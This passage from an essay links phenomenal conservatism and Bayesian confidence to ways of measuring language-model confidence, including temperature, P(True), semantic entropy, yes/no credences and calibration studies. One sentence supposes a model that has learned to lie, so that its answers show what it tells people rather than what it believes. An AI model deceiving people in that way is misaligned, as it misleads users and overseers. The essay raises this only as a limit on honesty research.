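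The rule does not determine where the new 90% comes from. A phenomenal conservative could hold that the seeming supplies it directly. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call one version of this the Oomph View, on which having a seeming should make a person more confident than merely knowing that they would have it. They think this is the best way to fit phenomenal conservatism to probability theory, partly because it explains how people might reasonably trust their own judgment over a friend's. If two equally good judges disagree about which horse won a race, each has their own seeming and only hears about the other's.

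But the view still gives strange results. If someone had told you that the next painting would strike you as the most beautiful in the world, you would not have concluded that it probably was the most beautiful. It is hard to see why having exactly the experience you expected should make that more than 50% likely.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio also show that the Oomph View can make changes in confidence predictable in a way that looks irrational. Suppose you are about to open your eyes. There is a 20% chance that you will have no seeming, and any seeming you do have is 90% likely to be accurate. The probability that you won't have a deceptive seeming is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. Suppose also that having a seeming would raise your confidence in its content to 95%. You then know in advance that your confidence that you don't have a deceptive seeming will rise from 92% to 95% if you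 have a seeming, and to 100% if you don't. If you know that your confidence will rise whatever happens, it's unclear why you should wait to raise it.

Another problem with letting an experience dictate the final probability is that the order of experiences then matters. If one glance sets the probability that a cloth is blue at 80% and the next sets it at 60%, you end at 60%, but the same two glances in the opposite order leave you at 80%.

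In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that an experience should supply an input that doesn't depend on the person's earlier probabilities. When there are two possibilities, the input multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If a glance has a factor of 3, someone who began at 50% ends at 75%, and someone who began at 10% ends at 25%. The order of two glances doesn't matter, since multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 2 and then by 3. Base rates still matter, because a claim that starts out very unlikely can remain unlikely after a strong input.

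Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating one weak experience would then make a person nearly certain. If each glance at the cloth multiplies the odds by 3, five glances multiply them by 243. Someone who began at 50% would become about 99.6% confident that the cloth is blue just by looking again in the same poor light. In Koriat's experiment, students judged the same pairs of lines five times. A student who picked the same line in every round had five seemings, but nobody would say these were five independent pieces of evidence, especially since Koriat included pairs that most people get wrong.

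It seems right to count later glances for less, because they are likely to repeat any mistake in the first. But this gives up part of what Field wanted, because how much an experience contributes then depends on what the person has already seen as well as on the experience itself. The fifth glance may feel exactly like the first and still deserve a factor close to 1.

### White's objection and Moretti's reply

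In 2006, Roger White objected to dogmatism, which is phenomenal conservatism about perception. Dogmatists say that seeming to see a hand gives you justification to believe that there is a hand, even without prior justification for ruling out that it is a fake. White uses probability theory to argue that you do need that prior justification.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that before looking, you think there is a 20% chance that a hand is in front of you, a 5% chance that it is a perfect fake, and a 75% chance that it is something else. Both a hand and a perfect fake would look like a hand, and nothing else would. You look, and it looks like a hand. This rules out the third possibility, so you should divide your confidence between the other two in the ratio 20 to 5. You should now be 80% confident that it is a hand and 20% confident that it is a fake.

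Your confidence that it is not a fake has fallen from 95% to 80%. Since nothing can be both a hand and a fake hand, you can't be more confident that it is a hand than that it isn't a fake. Your confidence that it is a hand can therefore be at most 80% after looking, which is lower than the 95% confidence you had beforehand that you would not be looking at a fake. White concludes that an experience can justify believing that there is a hand only if you are already justified in believing that there isn't a fake. If White is right, the experience doesn't provide enough justification by itself, however strong it is.

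Several philosophers have responded by revising the rules of probability. Nico Silins instead accepts White's limit but denies that the prior justification is part of what makes the experience justify a belief. He points out that anyone who seems to see a hand must have the concept of a hand, and so has justification for believing that a hand is a hand, but their perceptual justification doesn't have to rest on that trivial truth. Moretti, in *The Bayesian Objection*, thinks that Silins concedes too much, because phenomenal conservatives would have to show that people have justification in advance for ruling out every possible deception, which is much harder than showing that they have it for trivial truths.

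Moretti's own reply is that White uses the wrong evidence. White's calculation starts from your belief that there *appears* to be a hand, which supports the possibility of a fake hand because a fake would explain the appearance. Phenomenal conservatives instead take the evidence to be the seeming itself, whose content is that there is a hand. That content is incompatible with the hand being fake, and Moretti finds it very implausible that the seeming could support that possibility.

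Moretti illustrates the difference with four tables, two red and two white. A hidden red light makes one of the white tables look red. You know this, and you are facing one of the tables at random with your eyes closed. The probability that it is red is 1/2, and the probability that it isn't the disguised white one is 3/4. If you then learn that it looks red, three tables remain possible, and both probabilities become 2/3, which isn't enough to justify believing that it is red. But Moretti thinks that if you simply open your eyes and the table looks red, you are justified in believing that it is red, as long as you don't reflect on your experience. Once you notice that it looks red to you, your justification comes from your belief about the experience instead, and the probability that the table is red is again only 2/3.

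It is hard to accept that you had enough justification before you thought about your own mind. You already knew that the table might be under a red light, which is a standard undercutting defeater, and it is unclear why that knowledge should start to count only afterward.

Moretti himself argues in the 2017 paper that his reply is also of limited use against skeptics. To answer someone who says your experience might be an illusion, you have to think about your experience and how it could mislead you. If you can't rule those possibilities out, you lose the justification the seeming gave you, and if you can, your justification now depends on an inference. The reply may protect people who never consider whether they are being deceived, but it doesn't help anyone who is doing the calculation.

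### Seemings that defeat each other

Conflicting seemings raise a different problem for the idea that strength determines justification. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) argues against Huemer's stronger claim that, without defeaters, a belief is justified if and only if its content appears true. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal, but they also appear equal when someone holds a ruler against them. If each appearance defeats the other, neither belief is justified, yet people who have measured the lines are clearly justified in believing they are equal.

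Smithies's formulation offers a simple solution, which is that the stronger appearance should prevail when appearances conflict. The 2026 paper rejects this solution, along with those that rely on the number or quality of the appearances or on further appearances about them. It concludes that a person needs some justified beliefs that don't ultimately rest on appearances, so phenomenal conservatives should adopt a weaker principle.

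Part of the trouble comes from treating defeat as all or nothing. If seemings multiply odds, two that conflict needn't cancel. Suppose the lines are as likely to be equal as unequal before anyone looks, a glance favors unequal by 4 to 1, and the ruler favors equal by 50 to 1. The odds that they are unequal are then 4 to 50, or a probability of about 7%.

But we still need to explain why the ruler deserves 50 and the glance only 4. How strongly each appearance strikes someone at that moment can't alone settle which to trust, because the illusion may be just as striking as the reading on the ruler. People trust the ruler largely because they know that rulers are accurate. Huemer would say that this knowledge rests on other seemings, such as memories of how well rulers have worked, but the 2026 argument implies that this can't be the whole explanation.

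### Added weight and final credence

The strength of a seeming could determine how much weight it adds to a claim, which the Bayes factor measures. It could instead determine the credence that the person should end up with, which also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and on any other evidence. Content Irrelevance is most obviously wrong about final credence.

It is hard to tell from a final credence how much weight any particular seeming added. A person who starts at 50% and has a seeming with a Bayes factor of 9 should end at 90%, and so should a person who starts at 90% and has a seeming with a Bayes factor of 1, which adds nothing. A language model's figure of 90% could express either the weight a seeming added or a final credence.

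Changing the base rate shows the difference between the two quantities. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of people who are ill from 10% to 50%, while ill and healthy people are each as likely to seem ill as before. The Bayes factor for someone's seeming ill is still 9, but the right credence that they are ill rises from 50% to 90%.

Defeaters can also affect the two quantities differently. A rebutting defeater, such as the ruler's reading, can lower someone's credence that the lines are unequal without changing how much weight their first glance deserved. An undercutting defeater lowers the weight itself. Under strong red lamps, even a white object would look red, so an object's looking red has a factor close to 1. The object still looks just as red, so how strongly something seems true can stay the same while the weight it deserves falls almost to zero.

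The principle that stronger seemings give more justification is easier to defend if it is limited to how much justification a seeming adds, other things being equal. Even then, two equally strong seemings may not add the same amount. Two sticks may look exactly equal in length as strongly as they look shorter than a door. But the first seeming is more likely to be wrong, because sticks of slightly different lengths often look equal, while sticks longer than a door hardly ever look shorter than one. For a reliabilist, the amount should depend on how often such seemings are right. An internalist like Huemer would have to base it on what the person has reason to expect.

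## From token probabilities to a probability for a claim

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens. To get a probability for a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, researchers have to decide which strings of tokens express the claim and how to combine their probabilities. Different choices can give very different numbers for the same model and claim. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these numbers is the model's credence.

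### Temperature

Token probabilities depend partly on a setting that the user controls. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, has a parameter called the temperature, T. A token k with logit x_k gets the probability

p_k = e^(x_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(x_i ÷ T)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. They add up to 64.7, so the top token has a probability of 54.6 ÷ 64.7, or about 0.84. A temperature of 2 halves the logits, which lowers the top token's probability to 0.63. A temperature of 0.5 doubles them, which raises it to 0.98.

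Users choose a low temperature for predictable text and a high one for variety. In Keeling and Street's example, a model will usually finish "The cat sat on the" with a word like "mat" at a low temperature but might finish it with "train" or "pear" at a high one.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens that could follow a given text, but it can change which of two questions gets the more confident answer. Suppose the top answer to one question has a logit 1 higher than its only rival, while the top answer to another has a logit 3 higher than each of ten rivals. At a temperature of 1, the two top answers have probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.67. At 0.5, they have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.98. So we have to fix the temperature before we can say which answer the model is more confident in.

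The rule for picking tokens also affects how often each token is picked. Under top-k sampling, the model picks only from the k most probable tokens. Under top-p sampling, it picks from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. In the three-token case at a temperature of 1, top-k sampling with k = 2 raises the top token's chance from 0.84 to 0.88. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 leaves only the top token, so the model would pick it every time.

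### The probability of a whole answer

Most answers take more than one token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If a model gives "David" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "Fincher" 0.95, the answer "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.57.

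Long answers get tiny probabilities because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Keeling and Street note that fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. That needn't mean the model doubts the claim, since there are many ways to write a fifty-word sentence.

Researchers often correct for this with length normalization, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. This is the same as taking the Nth root of the product for an answer with N tokens:

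normalized score = P(answer | question)^(1/N)

The fifty-word sentence then scores 0.8. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that length normalization assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but the paper says the method has little theoretical justification.

Length normalization can also hide doubt about the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about who directed a film, with a probability of 0.3 for the director's surname and 0.99 for each of the other tokens. The product is about 0.27, which is close to the model's probability for the surname. The normalized score is 0.88, mostly because the rest of the sentence was easy to predict.

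Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens given both the question and the reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that Fincher directed the film, "Fincher" is almost certain to follow, even if the model could easily have reached another name by different reasoning. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found that confidence scores from token probabilities were often above 95%.

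### One answer in many wordings

Suppose someone asks a model to name the largest city in the United States, and it gives these probabilities to complete answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| New York | 0.30 |
| New York City | 0.22 |
| NYC | 0.08 |
| Chicago | 0.35 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The most probable single wording is "Chicago," but the model is much more likely to name New York, whose different wordings have a total probability of 0.60. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem, in which different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. One example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water and offers the choices "coffee cup," "whirlpool bath," "cup" and "puddle." A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub," a good answer that isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets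 little, so "puddle" might be the most probable of the four choices.

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can ignore everything that isn't on the list and divide each option's probability by the total for all the options:

P(option | list) = P(option | question) ÷ sum of P(each listed option | question)

In the invented case, if the options are "NYC" and "Chicago," New York gets 0.08 ÷ 0.43, or about 19%. If they are "New York" and "Chicago," it gets about 46%. If we add up the probabilities of all three wordings before dividing, it gets 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 63%. The model's probabilities are the same in all three calculations. Renormalized probabilities also add up to 1 even if every option on the list is false, so a high one may only mean that the other options were worse.

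Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition between wordings can't change a model's choice if the probability outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left, so "puddle" would lose even if all of that belonged to its synonyms. In the New York example, the gap between "Chicago" and "New York" is 0.05, while 0.35 lies outside the list, so competition can and does change the choice.

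They also found that putting the options in the prompt, along with one or two solved questions, reduces the problem. For models trained to follow instructions, two examples were enough that competition could have changed at most 5% of choices. But accuracy did not always improve, and for some models it fell substantially. A model can learn from the prompt which strings are acceptable answers without getting better at telling which one is right.

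Holtzman and colleagues instead divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "NYC" has a probability of 0.001 after the generic phrase and "Chicago" has 0.01. Then "NYC" scores 0.08 ÷ 0.001 = 80 and "Chicago" scores 0.35 ÷ 0.01 = 35, so the rarer string is no longer at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on an easier set from 74% to 63%. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the method penalizes answers that fit many questions.

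Holtzman's score is a little like a Bayes factor, because it measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, not how high that probability is. But the answer's probability is the probability that a string will appear in a text, and the question is not evidence about which city is largest. As Holtzman and colleagues say, language models learn what people are likely to write, which is not the same as what is plausible.

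### Asking whether an answer is true

Another way around the problem of wordings is to put the claim in the prompt. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the next token:

P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer, request to judge it)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of it for comparison. In that version, the model first answers the question several times. The prompt then lists all of these answers, identifies the most probable one, and asks whether it is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "a." The prompt can also include up to twenty solved examples.

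P(True) comes closer than the product to being a number about a claim, because the wording of the answer no longer takes probability away from it. But it measures how the model judges an answer, while the product measures how likely the model is to write it, and these can differ. A model might rarely name New York but give a high P(True) when someone else proposes it. P(True) also treats each proposal separately, so nothing stops a model from giving 0.8 to New York and 0.5 to Chicago. (Morrison allows for the same thing in people's perceptual confidence.)

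### Repeating the question

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, which doesn't require access to token probabilities. Keeling and Street imagine asking a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. If it names Fincher 95 times, its sample consistency for Fincher is 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the figure is 40%. Unlike Koriat's model of human confidence, this method counts answers rather than the considerations behind them.

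As the number of samples grows, the share of samples giving each answer approaches that answer's total probability across all its wordings, but a small sample can be far off. If a model has a 60% chance of naming New York and a researcher asks it ten times, there is about a one in three chance that New York's share will be 40% or lower, or 80% or higher.

Sampling works better than the product when a model reasons before it answers. The full probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

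P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Wang and colleagues sampled up to sixteen separate pieces of reasoning for a question and used the frequency of each answer as one measure of confidence. Suppose ten of the sixteen lead to one diagnosis and six to another, and the model always gives 0.97 to the diagnosis it has just argued for. The product of the answer's token probabilities would be 0.97 in every sample, but the frequencies would be 62.5% and 37.5%.

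Counting answers requires deciding which ones agree. Farquhar and colleagues automated this by treating two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" They had the model answer each question ten times and used GPT-3.5 to judge which answers entailed each other. Kuhn and colleagues had used a smaller model for this. When they labeled 300 answers by hand, the smaller model's judgments were right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another.

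Once the answers are in groups, the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. Farquhar and colleagues then calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread across different meanings:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome," ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although the model is much less uncertain about the city. Grouping the two Paris answers gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, for a semantic entropy of 0.33. For the question about the largest American city, grouping lowers the entropy from about 1.41 to 0.82, counting "anything else" as one answer.

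When token probabilities aren't available, Farquhar and colleagues compute entropy from the share of samples in each group, and call the result discrete semantic entropy. In their tests, it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities, and both detected wrong answers better than ordinary entropy did.

Semantic entropy describes a whole set of answers, so it isn't a degree of confidence in any one of them. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to New York and 0.4 to Chicago, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If it gives 0.6 to New York and 0.1 to each of four other cities, the entropy is 1.23, although New York's probability is the same. The probability of a claim's group is a better candidate for measuring how strongly that claim seems true to the model.

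Grouping answers is also difficult. When the model was asked what year the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998." These answers are compatible, but the exact date entails the year and not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and the model appeared uncertain.

Longer texts need extra steps because they contain many claims, and the model may mention different ones each time. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers grouped the new answers with the original claim. Each claim gets its own score, but that score depends on which questions the model happened to write.

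A model's answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. If asked to name a French city, it might say "Lyon" one time and "Nice" the next, and both would be right. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. If that is right, high semantic entropy alone doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

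Low semantic entropy can mislead too. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. When they asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. But a model that learned a common misconception from its training data may give the same wrong answer every time, so its semantic entropy would be low. The error would then be consistent in the way the Müller-Lyer illusion is for a person, who sees the lines as unequal at every glance.

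### Credences from "yes" and "no"

Researchers often infer what a model believes from these numbers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that there is no "stable underlying semantic belief." In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) try to justify this kind of inference by defining a model's credence in terms of its token probabilities.

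Hofweber and colleagues first ask whether a model has beliefs at all. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you are not. They argue that the internal states of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, do not aim at truth as beliefs do. Even if the model represents the world, a simple but false representation would not be defective if it helped the model predict text. They think that training which rewards truthful answers can make these states aim at truth, and that the states can then be beliefs. Connecting a camera to the model might do the same, as might training it on text that people had selected for its truth. They admit that human raters may be rewarding what the raters believe is true rather than what is true.

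Assuming a model has beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues measure their strength by asking, "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes," "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more," and do the same for all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence is then

cr(p) = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, other forms of assent 0.10, "no" 0.12, other forms of dissent 0.03, and everything else 0.25. Its credence in p is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. In practice nobody can list every form of assent, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no" as an approximation. Here that gives 0.50 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.81.

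Dividing by the total for assent and dissent removes replies that have nothing to do with p, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out expressions of confidence, such as "I'm certain that p" or "I doubt it." They want to be able to check whether a model says it is certain only when its credence is high, and the check would be partly circular if those expressions helped determine its credence.

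Hofweber and colleagues do not require the resulting numbers to obey the laws of probability. A model could have a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. They say this would make the model irrational, if it aims at truth, but would not show that it lacked credences. They call it irrational because James Joyce proved in 1998 that when credences break the laws of probability, there are always others that are closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. We can measure closeness by adding up the squares of the credences' distances from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that lower scores are better. Credences of 0.7 and 0.6 score 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 score about 0.41 and 0.61, which is better in both cases.

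*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether one type of real model obeys those laws. In a related experiment that Hofweber and colleagues describe, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text, which let them control how inconsistent the text was. The model's probabilities seemed to track that inconsistency. But when the researchers edited the model to change its beliefs, the results fell far short of what Bayesian updating requires.

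Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only "revealed belief," or what a model's answers suggest it believes. If a model learned to lie, its probability for "yes" would show what it was inclined to tell people, not what it believed. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying whether models are honest.

The definition also leaves out part of what Hofweber and colleagues mean by strength, which is that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence. The probability of "yes" after one question doesn't show how easily contrary evidence would change it. Two models could both give "yes" a probability of 0.9, but one might switch to "no" at the first objection while the other kept answering "yes". To tell them apart, researchers would have to test how stable the answers are, which is the subject of *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language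 Models* (2026).

### Whether the numbers measure credences

Keeling and Street are more skeptical. They consider two ways of reading talk of a model's confidence without attributing credences to the model. On the first, such talk is shorthand for token probabilities, but researchers talk about a model's confidence in claims about films or medicine, not just about which token comes next. On the second, it is a label for useful numbers that people can get from a model, whatever is going on inside it. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, which makes sense only if the models have some confidence to be honest about.

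On their reading, a model's credences would be the same kind of mental state as a person's, though in a different physical form. Some economists use "credence" for whatever probabilities best fit an agent's choices, but researchers who study language models don't usually infer credences from the models' choices.

Keeling and Street think credences might explain some of what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated space from text descriptions, but learned patterns in language might explain it too. Researchers have trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probes do better than chance, which suggests that the model carries information about truth. However, they might be picking up some other state that correlates with truth, and even a belief-like state need not come in degrees. In *Deflating Deflationism*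 (2025), Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues critically examine arguments that try to debunk the broader idea that models have minds.

Keeling and Street also object to each way of measuring models' credences, assuming models have any. They argue that no single report can be a direct reading of a model's credence, because the model may state a different figure each time someone asks.

One could ask the model for its confidence many times and see where the figures cluster, or ask the original question many times and count the answers. But both results depend on temperature. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, a user can raise the top answer's probability from 63% to 98% by lowering the temperature. If a model has credences, they should depend on the parameters it learned in training, not on a setting the user changes afterward.

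Keeling and Street reply to their own objection by arguing that a temperature of 1 is a natural choice rather than an arbitrary one. Training usually takes place at that temperature and adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions there. For similar reasons, Keeling and Street recommend top-p sampling with p = 1, which lets the model pick any token in proportion to its probability.

This seems right as an answer to the charge of arbitrariness, though published measurements don't always follow the advice. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but with top-p (p = 0.9) and top-k (k = 50) sampling, and Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8. More importantly, the reply shows only that certain settings reveal the probabilities the model learned, which could still be estimates of what text comes next rather than degrees of belief. Keeling and Street say we lack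 a positive reason to think a model's credences would show up in the frequencies of its answers, though they leave open that someone might supply one.

They object to using token probabilities directly because no rule they consider converts them into a probability for a claim. Equating the model's credence with the probability of "yes" ignores "sure" and "absolutely." Including those still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle," so the totals for "yes" and "no" won't sum to 1. The obvious next step is to divide each total by the sum of the two, which is essentially Hofweber and colleagues' definition.

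Keeling and Street reject this too, because of words like "probably," "perhaps" and "unlikely." These words express attitudes toward the claim, which "triangle" does not, so it seems wrong to ignore them, but it is unclear how to include them. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, those percentages measure how likely the model is to use each word, while the words themselves express different degrees of confidence. There is no obvious way to combine the two into a single number.

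Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out because they want to compare them with the model's credence, but the results can be strange. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05, "no" 0.01 and "I doubt it" 0.94. By their definition, its credence is 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or about 83%, although it will nearly always express doubt when asked. It seems more natural to say that the formula leaves out most of the evidence about the model's credence than that the model's words don't match its credence. The definition is more convincing when "yes" and "no" take up nearly all of the probability.

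The wording of the question causes a further problem. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing, but a model can give "yes" a different probability after each. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the difference is in the prompt. Researchers could average over many versions of the question, but Keeling and Street say they would need an independent reason to think that the average reflects the model's credence. People's answers also depend on phrasing. We don't conclude from this that people have no credences, but we also don't treat a person's answer to one phrasing as an exact measurement of their credence.

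## Whether token-based probabilities match how often a model is right

Researchers can check token-based probabilities against an answer key without settling whether these probabilities are credences. Since 2022, they have found fairly consistently that models trained only to predict text are well calibrated on many kinds of questions, and that later training often makes them overconfident.

### Multiple choice and self-evaluation

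*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all the tests used base models.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions. Each prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers read off the probability of each letter, so an answer's probability was not split among different wordings. On BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, the biggest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved questions. Calibration was also good on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models. A model can be calibrated on questions it often gets wrong, as long as it gives its answers low probabilities.

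Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the format. Both fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above," and even the largest model gave that option too little probability. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can handle ordinary options just by comparing them with each other. To use "none of the above" correctly, it has to judge whether each option is right on its own, which is closer to judging how strongly something seems true.

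The models did better when the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true. Half of the proposed answers were correct and half were wrong options picked at random. P(True) from the largest model was well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The models had more trouble judging answers they had written themselves. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. The examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC, which suggests that P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones nearly as well without them.

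Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models have trouble catching their own mistakes because these are the wrong answers they find most plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size found it easier to judge answers written by smaller models. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short.

### Predicting success from the question alone

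P(True) needs a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know." The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times at a temperature of 1. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share of correct answers.

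On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model was very well calibrated. To see whether it carried over to other tasks, the researchers compared a version trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code. Neither version trained on the math word problems. These are the AUROC scores:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
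|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia did better than chance on every task, but only slightly better on story completion and word problems. It was often poorly calibrated on new tasks, and was mostly underconfident. On story completion, it gave low scores to almost everything.

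P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. To test this, the researchers trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, though perhaps not much.

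P(IK) does respond sensibly to new information. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers added the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, even though they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without articles. Correct hints for math problems also raised P(IK) more than incorrect hints did, although incorrect hints partly misled the models.

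### Why predicting text produces calibration

Nobody trained the base models to give calibrated probabilities for their answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why calibration might emerge anyway. They imagine a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Next-word training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If there are only two possible answers and the training text always gives the right one, the average penalty is

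−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its 70% to 60%, the penalty would fall to about 0.673, the lowest value possible from changing that figure alone. This kind of miscalibration is easy to fix, so training should remove it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole texts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the texts that a model gives a probability above some threshold, and compare the total probability the model gives them with how often they occur. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down together could reduce the model's penalty. The researchers note that having the two match is a weaker condition than a low ECE, because it uses only one threshold.

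Calibration over meanings is harder to achieve, because to lower its confidence that Paris is the answer, a model has to lower the probability of every way of saying "Paris," starting with the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues infer that a base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, even if it can't predict which answer is correct.

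They tested this in over 650 experiments on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The questions covered trivia, hard factual questions and two levels of math. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, so the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found may partly reflect how well models handle multiple-choice formats.

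The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were better calibrated, as the theory implies. This test covered only five sizes of one model family on one set of grade-school math problems.

A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can give each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, pick one, and almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Their theory implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

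### What later training changes

Reinforcement learning has a different goal from next-word training. Suppose a model gets one point whenever it writes a correct answer. On the two-answer questions, where its preferred answer is right 60% of the time, it writes that answer with probability q. Its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so the reward pushes the probability toward 100%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the answer. Next-word training pushes it toward 60%.

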